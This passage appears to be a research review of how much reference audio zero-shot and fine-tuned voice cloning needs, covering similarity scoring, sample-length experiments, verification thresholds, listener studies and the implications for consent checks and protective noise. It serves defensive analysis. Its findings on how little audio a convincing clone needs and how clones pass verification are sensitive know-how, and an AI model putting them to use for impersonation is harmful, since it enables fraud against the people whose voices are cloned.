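# How much audio voice cloning needs, and what that means for consent checks and protective noise

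## How a voice is cloned and how closeness is measured

Voice cloning means making synthetic speech that sounds like a particular real person. It usually uses a text-to-speech system, software that turns written text into spoken audio. Ordinary text-to-speech uses a stock voice. A cloning system also takes a recording of the person to imitate (the reference audio) and can then read any text in something close to that person's voice. Cloning can give people who have lost their speech a voice like their old one, and it saves work on dubbing and audiobooks. It also lets strangers make recordings of people saying things they never said. *VoxMel TTS Technical Report* (2026), which describes a recent cloning system, warns of impersonation, voice synthesis without consent and attempts to fool software that recognises people by voice.

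The length of reference audio that cloning needs affects how many people are at risk, because many have left a few seconds of clean speech where a stranger can find it, but few have left hours.

### From hours of speech to seconds

Until about 2018, engineers mostly built a synthetic voice by training a model from scratch on many hours of one speaker's recordings. The English voice in *WaveNet* (2016), an early neural speech generator from Google, was trained on 24.6 hours of a professional's speech, and the Mandarin voice on 34.8 hours. Tacotron 2, presented in *Natural TTS Synthesis by Conditioning WaveNet on Mel Spectrogram Predictions* (Shen, Pang and colleagues, 2017), was also trained on 24.6 hours. In *Neural Voice Cloning with a Few Samples*, Arık, Chen and colleagues (2018) put the usual requirement at about 20 hours, then cloned new voices from a handful of short recordings. Microsoft's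 VALL-E, presented in *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), cloned voices from three seconds of audio. *Zero-Shot Voice Cloning for Synthetic Data Augmentation in Children's ASR* (2026) gives 3 to 10 seconds as the normal clip length for modern systems. The model released with *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report* (Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues, 2026) can clone voices in real time on a laptop or smartphone.

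One failed experiment helps explain the drop. *Speech Synthesis as Augmentation for Low-Resource ASR* (2020) got good speech from Tacotron 2 with 24 hours of one voice. With one hour of another, the best result was babble that strongly resembled the speaker's voice. An hour was therefore enough to capture the speaker's voice but far too little to learn how letters turn into sounds and how pitch moves through a sentence. Those skills are the larger part of what the model has to learn, but they are much the same from one speaker to the next, so other people's recordings can supply them.

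Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Transfer Learning from Speaker Verification to Multispeaker Text-To-Speech Synthesis*, split voice cloning into three parts. They trained a network called the speaker encoder on 36 million short utterances by 18,000 people until it could tell whether two clips came from the same person. The encoder reduces any clip to 256 numbers. A second network, trained on about 1,200 speakers, turned text and those numbers into a spectrogram (a chart of which frequencies sound when), and a vocoder turned the spectrogram into audio. The system could then clone a new speaker's voice without further training, using the numbers the encoder produced from a clip of about five seconds.

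Voice cloning still depends on many hours of speech, but those hours now come from people other than the person being cloned. VALL-E was trained on 60,000 hours of English from about 7,000 speakers. The model in *VoxCPM2 Technical Report* (2026) was trained on over 2 million hours, and the one in *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026) on over 5 million. Wang and colleagues tested what the sample of the target voice still contributes by withholding it from the first of VALL-E's two stages. The speech stayed just as clear, with speech recognition mishearing 5.9% of the words in both cases, but a score of likeness to the speaker fell from 0.585 to 0.236.

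### Two kinds of clone

A zero-shot clone, which vendors call an instant clone, is made by giving a finished model a short reference recording, with no further training. A fine-tuned clone, sold as a professional clone, is made by training the model further on one person's speech. Arık and colleagues compared early forms of both. Fine-tuning took between half a minute and five minutes per speaker and adjusted about 25 million of the model's internal values, while the zero-shot method computed 512 numbers in a few seconds. Listeners rated the fine-tuned speech as more natural than the zero-shot speech when the systems had ten samples of a speaker's voice, but less natural when they had only one.

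The two kinds of cloning are less distinct than the sales pages suggest. They differ in whether any training takes place, and a long recording does not guarantee that it does. For its professional clones, the system in *MiniMax-Speech* (2025) trains only the list of numbers that represents the speaker and leaves the model itself unchanged. *Beyond Fixed Targets* (2026) describes a way to personalise a model from a single reference clip.

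Zero-shot cloning works in two ways. In one, the model continues the reference recording, as VALL-E does. VALL-E converts audio into codes, with 75 steps a second and eight codes per step, so a three-second clip becomes 1,800 codes. It was trained to predict the next codes from the earlier ones. To clone a voice, it receives the clip's transcript followed by the new text, along with the clip's codes, and generates the codes that come next. The most likely continuation of a recording is more speech by the same person in the same room, and Wang and colleagues found that VALL-E kept the sample's echo and emotion as well as the voice.

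The other method uses the reference only as a description of the voice. The system either reduces the reference to a list of numbers or places it in a separate section at the front of the input, and the new speech does not continue from it. This method needs no transcript. (*MiniMax-Speech* uses "zero-shot" only for this method and calls continuation "one-shot"; most of the literature uses "zero-shot" for both.) Continuation tends to match the speaker more closely. VoxCPM2 can do either, and on a standard benchmark continuation scored higher than description in English (0.777 to 0.753) and Chinese (0.726 to 0.670), on a likeness scale with a maximum of 1.

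Continuation is more sensitive to transcript errors when the sample is very short. In *Beyond the Benchmark*, Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues (2026) replaced one word in the transcript that accompanies the clip. With three-word transcripts, 65% of the outputs showed signs of repeated or invented words. With transcripts longer than eight words, fewer than 20% did.

### Scoring a likeness

The list of numbers that stands for whose voice a recording contains is a speaker embedding. Any two embeddings from the same software can be compared by the angle between them, and the standard measure is the cosine of that angle, which *The effect of speech pathology on automatic speaker verification* (2022) gives as the normalised dot product:

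$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a_1b_1+a_2b_2+\dots+a_nb_n}{\sqrt{a_1^2+\dots+a_n^2}\;\sqrt{b_1^2+\dots+b_n^2}}$$

Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, but this example uses three. Suppose the reference is (2, 1, 2) and a clone is (1, 2, 2). The products of their matching entries add up to 2 + 2 + 4 = 8, and each list has magnitude 3, so the cosine is 8/(3 × 3), or 0.89. For another person's voice at (2, −2, 1), which also has magnitude 3, the products add up to 4 and the cosine is 0.44. Cosines range from −1 to 1. Papers on cloning report this figure, usually between the clone and its reference, as speaker similarity, or SIM.

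SIM values depend on the model that computed the embeddings. *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models* (Mikheev, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) scored the same clones with three embedding models, and Qwen3-TTS got 0.674, 0.938 and 0.839. The ranking of systems also changed, with IndexTTS2 beating Qwen3-TTS on two of the models and losing clearly on the third. *An Exploration of ECAPA-TDNN and x-vector Speaker Representations in Zero-shot Multi-speaker TTS* (2025) states that scores from different embedding models cannot be compared with each other. *No-Shot Text-to-Speech* (2026) tested whether cloning systems serve one group of speakers better than another, and for one system the three embedding models gave three different answers: yes, no and "no difference".

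Similarity scores are also easy to misread because two genuine recordings of the same person do not score 1. On the Chinese test in *MiniMax-Speech*, genuine recordings averaged 0.750 and the system's clones averaged 0.799. The clones probably scored higher because a clone picks up the microphone, room and mood of the clip it was made from, and the score rewards those matches too. Comparing the clone with a held-out recording, a genuine one that was not used to make it, gives a less inflated score.

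Speaker verification uses the same kind of score to accept or reject a speaker. *End-to-End Text-Dependent Speaker Verification* (2015) describes the procedure. A person first enrols by giving a few utterances, from which the system computes a speaker model. The system scores each later utterance against that model, often by cosine similarity, and accepts the speaker if the score passes a fixed threshold. The false acceptance rate is how often it accepts an impostor, and the false rejection rate is how often it rejects the right person.

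Raising the threshold lets in fewer impostors but refuses more genuine callers. Suppose 1,000 genuine callers and 1,000 impostors try a system. At a threshold of 0.5 it might let in 40 impostors and refuse 5 genuine callers; at 0.7 it might let in 5 impostors and refuse 60 genuine callers. Somewhere in between, the two error rates are equal, say at 20 callers each, or 2%. This is the equal error rate (EER). It is useful for comparing systems, but a system doesn't have to run at that threshold. *Bias in Automated Speaker Recognition* (2022) treats the threshold as a design decision that depends on the application, and a reasonable threshold for a bank will differ from one for a smart speaker.

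*Out of a hundred trials, how many errors does your speaker verifier* (2021) warns that when operators set the threshold so that exactly 1% of impostors pass, the 1% holds only for the data they used to set it. The impostors in such data are usually other people speaking in their own voices, so the figure does not guarantee that only 1% of clones will pass.

Listeners can rate a voice sample from 1 to 5, and the average of their ratings is its mean opinion score (MOS). Shen and colleagues had at least eight people rate the naturalness of each sample in half-point steps; Tacotron 2 got 4.53 and the professional recordings 4.58. Raters can score likeness in the same way. For comparison, Jia and colleagues also had raters score pairs of real clips. On clean recordings, two clips of one person averaged 4.67 for likeness, clips of two different people of the same gender 2.25, and clips of a man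 and a woman 1.15. Clones of people outside the training data got 3.28, well below the score for two clips of the same person but clearly above the score for two people of the same gender.

Listeners' scores depend on what they are told to judge. Jia and colleagues told raters to ignore audio quality and judge only the speakers, whereas *Do Not Mimic My Voice* (2025) asked raters to consider speaking style, acoustic conditions and background noise too. Scores are also nearing the top of the scale. In the listening test in *VoxCPM2 Technical Report*, five current systems all scored between 4.65 and 4.74 for likeness. Some studies use software instead of listeners, as *Generative Data Augmentation Challenge* (2025) did with UTMOS, a program that predicts the rating people would give.

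Word error rate (WER) measures how intelligible the speech is. *Selective Classifier-Free Guidance for Zero-Shot Text-to-Speech* (Zheng and Maleki, 2025) describes the usual method, which is to run speech recognition on the synthetic audio, compare the result with the intended text, and count the words added, dropped or replaced. Two such errors in a ten-word sentence give a WER of 20%. For Chinese, researchers count characters instead of words. WER does not measure whether a clone sounds like the person it copies. On the Chinese test, the MiniMax clones had an error rate of 0.83%, lower than the 1.25% for the real recordings.

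### Three meanings of "enough"

Someone who says that five seconds are enough to clone a voice may mean any of three things.

- **Enough for a similarity score.** The SIM has reached the level of two genuine recordings of the person, or more audio no longer raises it much.
- **Enough to convince a listener.** People who hear the clone take it for the person. (Many tests ask only whether it sounds like a real recording, which is a different question.)
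- **Enough to pass verification.** The score clears the threshold of some particular system. A clone at 0.65 gets in where the threshold is 0.6 and stays out where it is 0.7, though it sounds the same in both places.

Different measures of closeness may give different answers for how many seconds of audio a clone needs. *Rethinking Automated Voice Similarity by Shifting from EER to Embedding Geometry* (2026) points out that people hear similarity in degrees, while speaker verification only classifies pairs of voices as same or different. In *Do speech foundation models perceive speaker similarity as humans do?*, Kishi, Yagi and colleagues (2026) treated the match between embeddings and human hearing as an open question and tested it on more than 40 models.

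A small experiment by Baroudi and colleagues is the clearest evidence that the measures can give different results. They cloned voices from recordings of meetings with four systems, running Qwen3-TTS in both of its modes. For each set-up, three listeners judged 100 pairs of clips, each pair a real clip and a clone of the same sentence, and picked the one they thought was real. A listener guessing at random would pick the clone half the time. The researchers also ran an anti-spoofing detector, software that judges whether speech is synthetic, regardless of whose voice it resembles.

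| System | Speaker similarity (0–100) | Listeners picked the clone as real | Detector flagged the clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| F5-TTS | 64.7 | 1.0% | 36% |
| XTTS-v2 | 59.4 | 6.0% | 89% |
| Qwen3-TTS, continuing the clip | 52.2 | 27.0% | 13% |
| Qwen3-TTS, embedding only | 43.6 | 35.6% | 1% |
| Chatterbox | 24.4 | 9.0% | 24% |

The system with the most similar voices fooled almost nobody. Across the five set-ups, the rank correlation between similarity and fooling listeners was −0.70. With only five points and three listeners from one workplace, that could easily be chance, so it is weak evidence that a closer likeness makes a clone less convincing. The F5-TTS row does show that a high similarity score does not guarantee a convincing clone. The detector ranked the systems differently again, and it also flagged 14 to 19% of the genuine recordings. It cannot replace a verification test either,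 since a detector could flag a clone as synthetic even when the clone matches the enrolled voice.

### Why the length matters

Watermarks in synthetic audio and detection help identify clones that already exist. Consent checks and protective noise are meant to prevent cloning, and both rely on assumptions about how hard it is to get usable audio.

A consent check is any step by which a cloning service tries to establish that the person being cloned has agreed. It may be self-attestation, where the user states that they have the right to clone the voice, or a live reading, where the person being cloned must read an unpredictable sentence aloud. When cloning took twenty hours of studio speech, the speaker more or less had to cooperate, so having the recordings was some evidence of consent. Now that five seconds from a voicemail greeting can be enough, having a recording is no longer evidence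 of consent, and the service has to rely entirely on the check.

A protective perturbation is a small change that people add to a recording before they publish it, so that cloning systems copy the wrong voice. Its designers may test it white-box, knowing the inner workings of the cloning model, or black-box, without that knowledge. A cloner may also try purification, which is processing meant to remove the change. Even a perturbation that worked under all these conditions would protect only the recordings that carry it. Perturbing most of one's published speech would be enough against a cloner who needs hours of it, but not against one who needs five seconds and can find a single old clip without the perturbation.

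## Experiments that vary the length of the sample

To measure the effect of sample length, researchers clone the same people from clips of several lengths, keep the model and the text the same, and score the results. Five papers from 2026 report tests of this kind. In all of them, the clones resembled the person more closely as the clip grew from its shortest length. More audio stopped helping at 4 seconds in one paper and at 20 to 30 seconds in another, while a third found no such point within 24 seconds. Part of that variation comes from differences between cloning systems, but a good part comes from how the teams measured.

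### Thirty speakers at four lengths

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the cleanest of these tests in *RSE-TTS*. Their small English model reduces any reference clip to eight vectors of 768 numbers each, then generates speech from them. The speech generator therefore receives the same amount of voice data whether the clip lasts 3 seconds or 24, so any benefit of a longer clip has to come from a better summary of the voice.

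The team took one recording of each of 30 speakers from EARS, a corpus made in an echo-free room, and cut excerpts of roughly 3, 6, 12 and 24 seconds from the start of each recording. The model cloned the voice from each excerpt and read the same four sentences in it. The team then compared each clone with a different real recording of the same person. Mean similarity was 0.378 at 3 seconds, 0.448 at 6, 0.518 at 12 and 0.569 at 24.

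Lengthening the sample from 3 to 12 seconds raised the score for 28 of the 30 speakers, and the 95% confidence interval for the average gain was 0.112 to 0.165. At 24 seconds, all 30 speakers scored higher than at 3 seconds.

The design favors the short clips. Besides the eight vectors, the model takes in an ordinary speaker embedding of 192 numbers, which the team always computed from the 24-second excerpt, so even the "3-second" clones drew on 24 seconds of speech. This was a sensible way for Ma and colleagues to test whether the eight vectors alone improve with more speech, but someone who holds only 3 seconds of a voice would not have the 24-second embedding.

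Another experiment in the same paper suggests how much the part held at 24 seconds helped. The team tried to predict the embedding of a person's other recordings from the model's representation of one clip. Across 63 speakers, the predictions reached a cosine of 0.438 using the ordinary embedding alone, 0.439 using the eight vectors alone and 0.469 using both. The part held at 24 seconds therefore contains about as much information about the voice as the part the team varied. A clone made from only 3 seconds of audio would probably score below 0.378, so the true curve is probably steeper than the published one.

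### The gain from each doubling

Each of the four lengths is double the one before, so the effect of each doubling is easy to read from the figures but hard to see in a plot against seconds.

| Step | Rise in similarity | Seconds added | Rise per added second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 s to 6 s | 0.070 | 3 | 0.023 |
| 6 s to 12 s | 0.070 | 6 | 0.012 |
| 12 s to 24 s | 0.051 | 12 | 0.004 |

An equal gain from each doubling is the mark of a logarithmic curve. If the first two steps set the pattern, similarity after *t* seconds would be

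$$S(t)\approx 0.378+0.070\,\log_2\!\left(\frac{t}{3}\right)$$

At 24 seconds, three doublings from the start, this formula gives 0.588. Ma and colleagues measured 0.569, so the curve has begun to fall below the logarithm. It has not levelled off, though, and four points are too few to tell where it would.

When these results are plotted against seconds, the slope falls more than fivefold between the first step and the last, so the benefit could easily be taken to level off at around 12 seconds. The same four points lie almost on a straight line when plotted against doublings of the sample length. Some of the disagreement about plateaus comes from whether writers are thinking in seconds or in doublings.

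For someone trying to guard against cloning by publishing less audio, cutting a clip from 24 seconds to 12 would have lowered the clone's similarity by 0.051. Cutting it to 3 seconds would have lowered it by 0.191, but would have left very little to publish.

### Where other teams put the plateau

In *MambaVoiceCloning*, Kumar, Wang and colleagues (2026) used crowd workers instead of software to rate clones of speakers who were not in the model's training data. They tested 20 speakers with five sentences each, and between five and ten native listeners rated each clip on a scale from 1 to 5. Likeness to the speaker averaged 3.87 with a 2-second reference, 3.94 with 4 seconds, 4.02 with 6 and 4.03 with 8. Naturalness ratings also rose over the same range, from 4.03 to 4.19. They conclude that both measures level off at around 6 to 8 seconds.

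The ratings are too uncertain to support that. Each likeness figure has a margin of ±0.09 or ±0.10, so the intervals for neighbouring lengths overlap heavily, and even those for 2 and 8 seconds overlap slightly. If the ratings for 2 and 8 seconds are independent, the difference of 0.16 between them has a margin of about ±0.13, so some gain is likely but its size is uncertain. Elsewhere in the paper, the same system scores 4.09 for likeness with its standard 6-second reference on the same corpus, compared with 4.02 in this experiment. That difference is as large as the gain from 2 seconds to 4.

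The case for a plateau is even weaker when sample length is measured in doublings. Likeness rose by 0.07 from 2 to 4 seconds and by 0.09 from 4 to 8. It appeared to stop rising between 6 and 8 seconds, but that is less than half a doubling. A steady rise would add only about 0.03 over that range, and the listeners' ratings are too imprecise to show a difference that small.

These listeners rated a clone made from 2 seconds of speech only slightly less like the speaker than one made from 8 seconds. In another of the paper's listening tests, on audiobook recordings, genuine speech scored 4.35 for likeness. Comparing the clones with that score is rough because the corpora differ, but it suggests that at these lengths the system's own shortcomings reduced likeness more than the shortness of the clip did.

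Mikheev and colleagues, who added voice cloning to a model that generates video with sound, found the earliest plateau. They ran 82 variations on part of their benchmark to see which settings mattered. Similarity rose steadily as the reference lengthened from about 1 second to 4 seconds, and longer clips gave negligible improvement. Below 2 seconds, the score from Resemblyzer, one of their three embedding models, dropped sharply. They suspect the component that turns the clip into an embedding is responsible, since the part that generates the speech can't reproduce the voice better than the embedding describes it.

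The widest comparison is Jin, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *RVCBench*. RVCBench is a benchmark of how well cloning systems hold up when conditions are less tidy than in a laboratory. It has 14,370 test items from 204 speakers, drawn from eight public sources, and Jin and colleagues ran 18 openly available models through it. The items cover four kinds of trouble:

- awkward input, such as accents or badly formatted text
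- hard generation tasks, such as long texts and other languages
- damage to the output, such as compression and telephone bandwidth
- noise in the reference, including protective noise that its owner added on purpose

A typical item gives the model a clip of a speaker and the text of a sentence that the same speaker recorded on another occasion. The model reads the sentence in the voice of the clip, and software compares the result with the real recording. The software uses an embedding model called ECAPA-TDNN to measure how alike the voices are. It also measures mel-cepstral distortion, which is how far the frequencies in the clone differ from those in the real recording once the two are aligned in time. Jin and colleagues re-paired clips and texts instead of using the source collections' pairs, to make it less likely that a model had already seen a test item in training.

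The tests of sample length used LibriTTS, a collection of audiobook readings. Similarity rose and distortion fell fastest as the clip grew from a few seconds to roughly 8 to 12 seconds, and the gains tapered off after that. CosyVoice, Higgs Audio and MGM-Omni kept improving with longer clips, whereas StyleTTS2 and OZSpeech barely improved. StyleTTS2 and OZSpeech were also weak overall, with average similarity scores of 0.23 and 0.39 on the audiobook material, against 0.58 for CosyVoice. Longer clips seem to help most in systems that already work well with short ones. The system that Kumar and colleagues tested shares its speech-generating back end with StyleTTS2 and averages the whole reference clip into one vector, which may be why it gained so little from longer clips.

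Saygili, Kaplaner and colleagues (2026) tested much longer references in *Alania-2*. They work for PatientDesk AI, which sells Alania-2, a Turkish system. They cloned four speakers from the first 5 to 120 seconds of their recordings, using three texts and three random seeds for each, and compared the clones with held-out recordings. Similarity rose from 0.56 at 5 seconds to between 0.64 and 0.67 at 20 to 30 seconds, or about 0.04 for each doubling of length. That is a little over half the rate in the first steps of the RSE-TTS curve, although the two teams used different embedding models, whose scales do not match.

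With references longer than 30 seconds, the speech itself became much less intelligible. Speech recognition got 47% of the characters wrong with a 60-second reference and 90% with a 120-second one. In these tests, the system used the reference only as a description of the voice. When it instead generated speech as a continuation of the reference recording, the output was already unusable with a 20-second reference, and the system skipped about half of every text with references of that length or longer.

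The company first launched its instant clones in the continuing mode, and users complained of missing words, silences and loops. After it switched to the descriptive mode, the share of skipped words fell from 21.9% to 1.7% over 200 test streams. Similarity on clean recordings barely changed, from 0.569 to 0.568. On VoxCPM2, whose architecture Alania-2 shares, the continuing mode scored higher for likeness, so the better mode seems to depend on the model and the length of the clip.

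| Test | People cloned | Clip lengths | What the clone was compared with | Where the gains fade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mikheev and colleagues | Part of a 30-speaker set | From about 1 s | The clip itself, or an average that includes it | 4 s |
| Kumar and colleagues | 20 | 2–8 s | Listeners' sense of the speaker | 6–8 s, by the authors' reading |
| Jin and colleagues | Up to 40 | From a few seconds | A real recording of the same sentence | Roughly 8–12 s |
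| Saygili and colleagues | 4 | 5–120 s | A held-out recording | 20–30 s, then breakdown |
| Ma and colleagues | 30 | 3–24 s | A held-out recording | Not by 24 s |

### Why the plateaus differ

The order of the rows suggests that the scoring method may affect when longer samples stop helping. Gains leveled off earliest in the test that scored clones against their own reference clips, and lasted longer in the tests that used other recordings of the speaker.

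*HeyGen Voice* (2026), a report from a talking-video company, shows how much a clone's score depends on which recording it is compared with. Its benchmark has 331 cases, each with two recordings of one person taken from different videos. Several commercial systems cloned the voice using up to 60 seconds of speech from one recording, and software compared the clone with both. Clones by ElevenLabs v4 scored 0.712 against the recording they came from and 0.556 against the other, while those by Cartesia Sonic 3.6 scored 0.745 and 0.582. The gaps were about the same size for HeyGen's own two settings.

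The recording that a clone is scored against should affect how the score changes with sample length, as well as how high it is. The first seconds of a sample already contain the sound of the room and microphone, so a score that rewards copying that sound will rise early and then level off. Later seconds show how the person sounds on other words and at other moments, which helps mainly when the clone is scored against a different recording. The pattern in the table fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because the five tests also used five different sets of cloning systems.

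An embedding computed from one second of speech describes any voice unreliably. If the score compares a clone with such a short clip, part of any sharp fall in the score below 2 seconds may come from the measurement rather than the clone.

The embedding models also differ in how sensitive they are to improvement. Mikheev and colleagues compared their larger model with an older system, XTTS-v2, on identical sets of clips. The gap between the two was 0.191 with ECAPA-TDNN (0.766 against 0.575), 0.050 with Resemblyzer, and only 0.021 with an embedding model called WavLM-SV. A team that plotted a length curve with WavLM-SV would see it flatten at a much shorter length than a team that used ECAPA-TDNN.

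Another cause is the length of the references used in training. Mikheev and colleagues trained their system on references of 1.2 to 4 seconds, and it stopped improving at 4 seconds. Ma and colleagues kept reference recordings whole in training instead of trimming them to a fixed length, and their system was still improving at 24 seconds. The genuine Turkish speech collected for Alania-2 came in segments with a median length of 9.9 seconds, which may explain why a 60-second reference caused problems for the model, although the paper does not give a cause. If this is right, a plateau depends at least as much on the developers' choices as on the voice, and a later model trained on longer references could keep improving past it.

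Recording quality can matter as much as length. Saygili and colleagues compared two ways of choosing 20 seconds from a longer recording. The first 20 seconds gave a similarity of 0.637, while the cleanest 20 seconds gave 0.672 and fewer recognition errors. That gain of 0.035 is nearly what they got from doubling the length of the clip. Bad audio did more harm than short audio, and background noise 12 decibels below the speech made the model skip 29% to 49% of the words.

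Jin and colleagues also found that every model they tested lost likeness and naturalness as a second voice in the reference grew louder, but about half kept their word error rate when the reference contained ordinary background noise. Mikheev and colleagues found that cleaning up a noisy amateur recording before cloning helped, but that doing the same to a clean clip could slightly lower its score. Transcripts also matter for systems that need them. When Ma and colleagues gave their model the reference transcript with its words in reverse order, similarity dropped from 0.538 to 0.497, more than half the gain from doubling the clip's length.

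Most of the clips in the length experiments were cleaner than those a stranger would find. Kumar and colleagues and Mikheev and colleagues used VCTK, a corpus of studio recordings, and Ma and colleagues used speech from an echo-free room. The finding that a few seconds are enough therefore applies to clean recordings. A voicemail greeting recorded in a kitchen may need to be longer to give the same result, or may not give it at any length.

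### Fine-tuning on minutes of speech

Zero-shot clones improve little with more than half a minute of audio, and Alania-2 shows that some systems cannot use more. Training the model further on the person's speech is one way to use minutes of audio.

In an early comparison from 2018, Arık and colleagues trained a model on 820 hours of speech by 2,484 people, then cloned speakers from a different corpus using between 1 and 100 short recordings of each. They called further training "speaker adaptation" and the instant method "speaker encoding". They tested the results with software that tried to identify the right person out of 108 and with speaker verification software.

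Both methods improved with more recordings. For adaptation, the share of clones that the software matched to the right person rose markedly up to about ten recordings. With more than five recordings, adjusting the whole model beat every other method. With fewer, it overfitted, meaning that the model learned the particular sentences it was given instead of the voice, and Arık and colleagues had to stop training early to prevent this. Adjusting only the 128 numbers that represented the speaker was less prone to overfitting with little data but took about eight hours per voice, while adjusting the whole model took minutes. Adaptation also needed transcripts, whereas encoding needed only audio.

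When the team trained their speaker encoder from scratch together with the rest of the system, it tended to produce an average voice, because that kept the overall error low. This helps explain why short samples give approximate voices. The team avoided the problem by training the encoder separately to reproduce embeddings that the model had already learned.

Alania-2 offers the same choice today. For a fine-tuned clone, the company trains an adapter on one voice. The adapter is a small set of extra weights added to a shared model, whose weights stay fixed. Customers supply one to five minutes of speech. The software cuts it into pieces of 3 to 15 seconds, drops the noisy ones, sets a tenth aside for testing and trains for 200 to 400 steps, depending on how much speech there is. Training takes about two minutes on one graphics processor. The company uses the adapter only if it raises similarity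 by at least 0.02 over the instant clone without adding too many recognition errors.

Saygili and colleagues measured 0.651 for instant clones and 0.770 for fine-tuned ones across four speakers, five texts and three seeds. A second run through the company's live serving software gave 0.659 and 0.772. The gain of about 0.12 from fine-tuning is larger than the instant clones' gain from increasing the reference from 5 seconds to 30. Clarity fell slightly with fine-tuning, as the share of misrecognised characters rose from 1.9% to 2.6%.

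It is much less clear how much speech the adapter needs. Saygili and colleagues trained two adapters for one speaker, one on 78 seconds of speech and one on 580. The first reached a similarity of 0.72 and the second 0.68, so more than seven times as much speech did not help. They take this to mean that matching the recording session matters more than the amount of audio, at least at this scale. This is plausible because speech gathered over several sessions mixes microphones, rooms and moods, and the adapter has to average over them.

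The result comes from a single speaker, and the authors warn against reading much into score differences smaller than 0.05. The difference here is 0.04, so the result is poor evidence that ten minutes of speech is worse than one, though it is decent evidence that a convincing fine-tuned clone doesn't need ten.

The session effect also casts some doubt on the 0.12 gain from fine-tuning. If the genuine recordings used for scoring came from the same uploads as the training speech, part of that gain would come from the clone learning the sound of the room. The company's own accept-or-reject test has this overlap, because the tenth of the speech it sets aside comes from the customer's upload.

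A recorded talk or podcast appearance usually contains several minutes of one person speaking, which is enough for a fine-tuned clone if the Alania-2 figures hold for other systems.

### Calm voices and single sentences

Four speakers are too few to show whether some voices need more audio than others, and 20 or 30 are not many. Jin and colleagues found that distortion varied between accent groups, but they did not rank the accents because the Australian, British, New Zealand and Welsh groups each had only one speaker. None of these five papers reports the effect of sample length separately by accent, age or sex. A person whose accent is rare in the training data might be harder to clone from 3 seconds of audio, and these experiments would not show it.

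Language also affects similarity, which fell by about 0.05 in tests by Mikheev and colleagues when the reference and the new text were in different languages. Alania-2 did far worse when it had to produce Turkish speech from an English recording, with a similarity of 0.41. A model more than four times its size, which the team trained further on the same data, reached 0.64.

VCTK and LibriTTS are recordings of people reading sentences and books aloud in an even tone, and a clone copies the tone along with the voice. Ma and colleagues showed this with speakers who had read the same passage in several ways. Clips read slowly made the clones' new sentences 13.4% longer, clips read fast made them 7.0% shorter, and high-pitched clips raised the pitch by about six semitones. If a clone copies the speaking style of the clip, a longer clip of the same calm reading will not help it reproduce how the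 person sounds when frightened.

Similarity scores are unreliable when the speaking style changes. Saygili and colleagues found that when they instructed their system to speak in a different style, the output's similarity to the plain version of the same voice fell from about 0.91 to between 0.64 and 0.80. That drop is at least as large as the gain from lengthening the reference from 5 seconds to 30. A clone that reproduced the speaker's anger perfectly could therefore score lower than one that spoke flatly.

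Jin and colleagues tested emotion directly, though not at different clip lengths. They gave voice cloning systems scripts from real robocall scams and had an AI model, Gemini 3 Flash, rate from 0 to 3 how well the speech matched the text's emotion. Overall, the systems scored lower on the scam scripts than on neutral sentences, even though urgency and fear are easier to recognise in the wording of a scam. These ratings also come from software, and they don't measure whether a worried listener would notice the mismatch.

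Long calls are difficult for a different reason, which is the length of the speech to be generated. Most of the clones in the length experiments lasted about a sentence. Jin and colleagues found that all their models got more words wrong when the text was long. Saygili and colleagues split long texts into pieces of at most 140 characters. When they generated each piece as a continuation of the end of the previous one, similarity fell by 0.058 to 0.074 and the voice drifted as the text went on. Their service now generates every piece from the original reference clip.

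## Listening experiments

Software scored most of the clones in the length experiments. To test whether people would believe a clone, researchers mix clones with real recordings and ask listeners either whether two clips come from the same person or whether a single clip is of a real person. Clones fool far more people on the first question.

### A minute of speech and 604 listeners

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, asked both questions about the same set of voices. They cloned the voices of 220 American speakers with the instant cloning service of ElevenLabs, a company that sells synthetic speech, using recordings of each speaker's answers to the first two prompts. The article does not give the length of these recordings, but *The DeepSpeak Dataset* (Barrington, Bohacek and Farid, 2024) describes them. The speakers read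 ten short sentences designed for testing speech equipment, then a paragraph that linguists use to compare accents, and the readings averaged 30 seconds. Ten such sentences take about that long to read aloud, so the average is almost certainly per reading, which means the service received about a minute of speech from each person.

For the identity question, 304 listeners heard pairs of clips with different words and decided whether the same person was speaking in both. The team did not tell them that some voices were synthetic. For pairs from two different people, the team matched each speaker with the person in the collection whose speaker embedding was closest, so that listeners could not rely on obvious differences. The median listener answered "same person" for every pair of genuine clips from one speaker, for 83% of pairs in which one clip was a clone, and for 11% of pairs from two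 different people.

On that scale, a clone is about four-fifths of the way from a similar stranger to the person cloned. The same calculation for the likeness ratings that Jia and colleagues collected in 2018 gives a little over two-fifths. The comparison is rough because their raters used a five-point scale, and some of the improvement may come from the newer clones being made from longer samples.

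When the pairs contained a clone, only 27% of the listeners judged that both recordings in every pair came from one person, compared with 59% when the pairs were genuine.

Another 300 listeners heard clips one at a time, half of which were clones, and said whether each was real or AI-generated. They knew what to listen for and had heard two examples of each kind. They correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices (guessing would give 50%). About a fifth of the listeners did no better than chance on the clones.

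### Four minutes of speech and cleaned recordings

Earlier studies had found that people often judge AI-generated faces more real than photographs of real ones. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, looked for the same effect in voices. They also used ElevenLabs' instant cloning, but gave it around four minutes of speech from each of 40 speakers in the VCTK corpus. For comparison, they used the company's software to generate 40 generic voices, which don't copy a real person, by choosing a gender, age and accent.

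Fifty listeners took part in each of three experiments, which differed in the voices they contained. The table gives the share of each kind of voice that listeners labelled human.

| Voices in the experiment | Generic voices | Clones | Real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic voices and real people | 41% | – | 81% |
| Clones and real people | – | 58% | 62% |
| All three | 39% | 70% | 72% |

Listeners who heard both cloned and real voices rated them almost equally real. On a scale from 0 to 100, clones averaged 56.6 and real voices 57.6 when those were the only two kinds, and 63.0 and 63.8 when generic voices were included. The clones could therefore sound as real as the recordings but not, on average, more real. Some clones were rated higher than their originals, but each voice spoke only one sentence, which is too little to conclude much about any one pair.

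All three experiments used the same 40 human recordings, but the share that listeners labelled human ranged from 62% to 81%. Listeners were more likely to label the recordings human when they heard them alongside the cruder generic voices than alongside good clones. Percentages from different tests of this kind therefore cannot be compared directly.

Psychologists get round part of this problem with a measure of sensitivity called d′ (d-prime):

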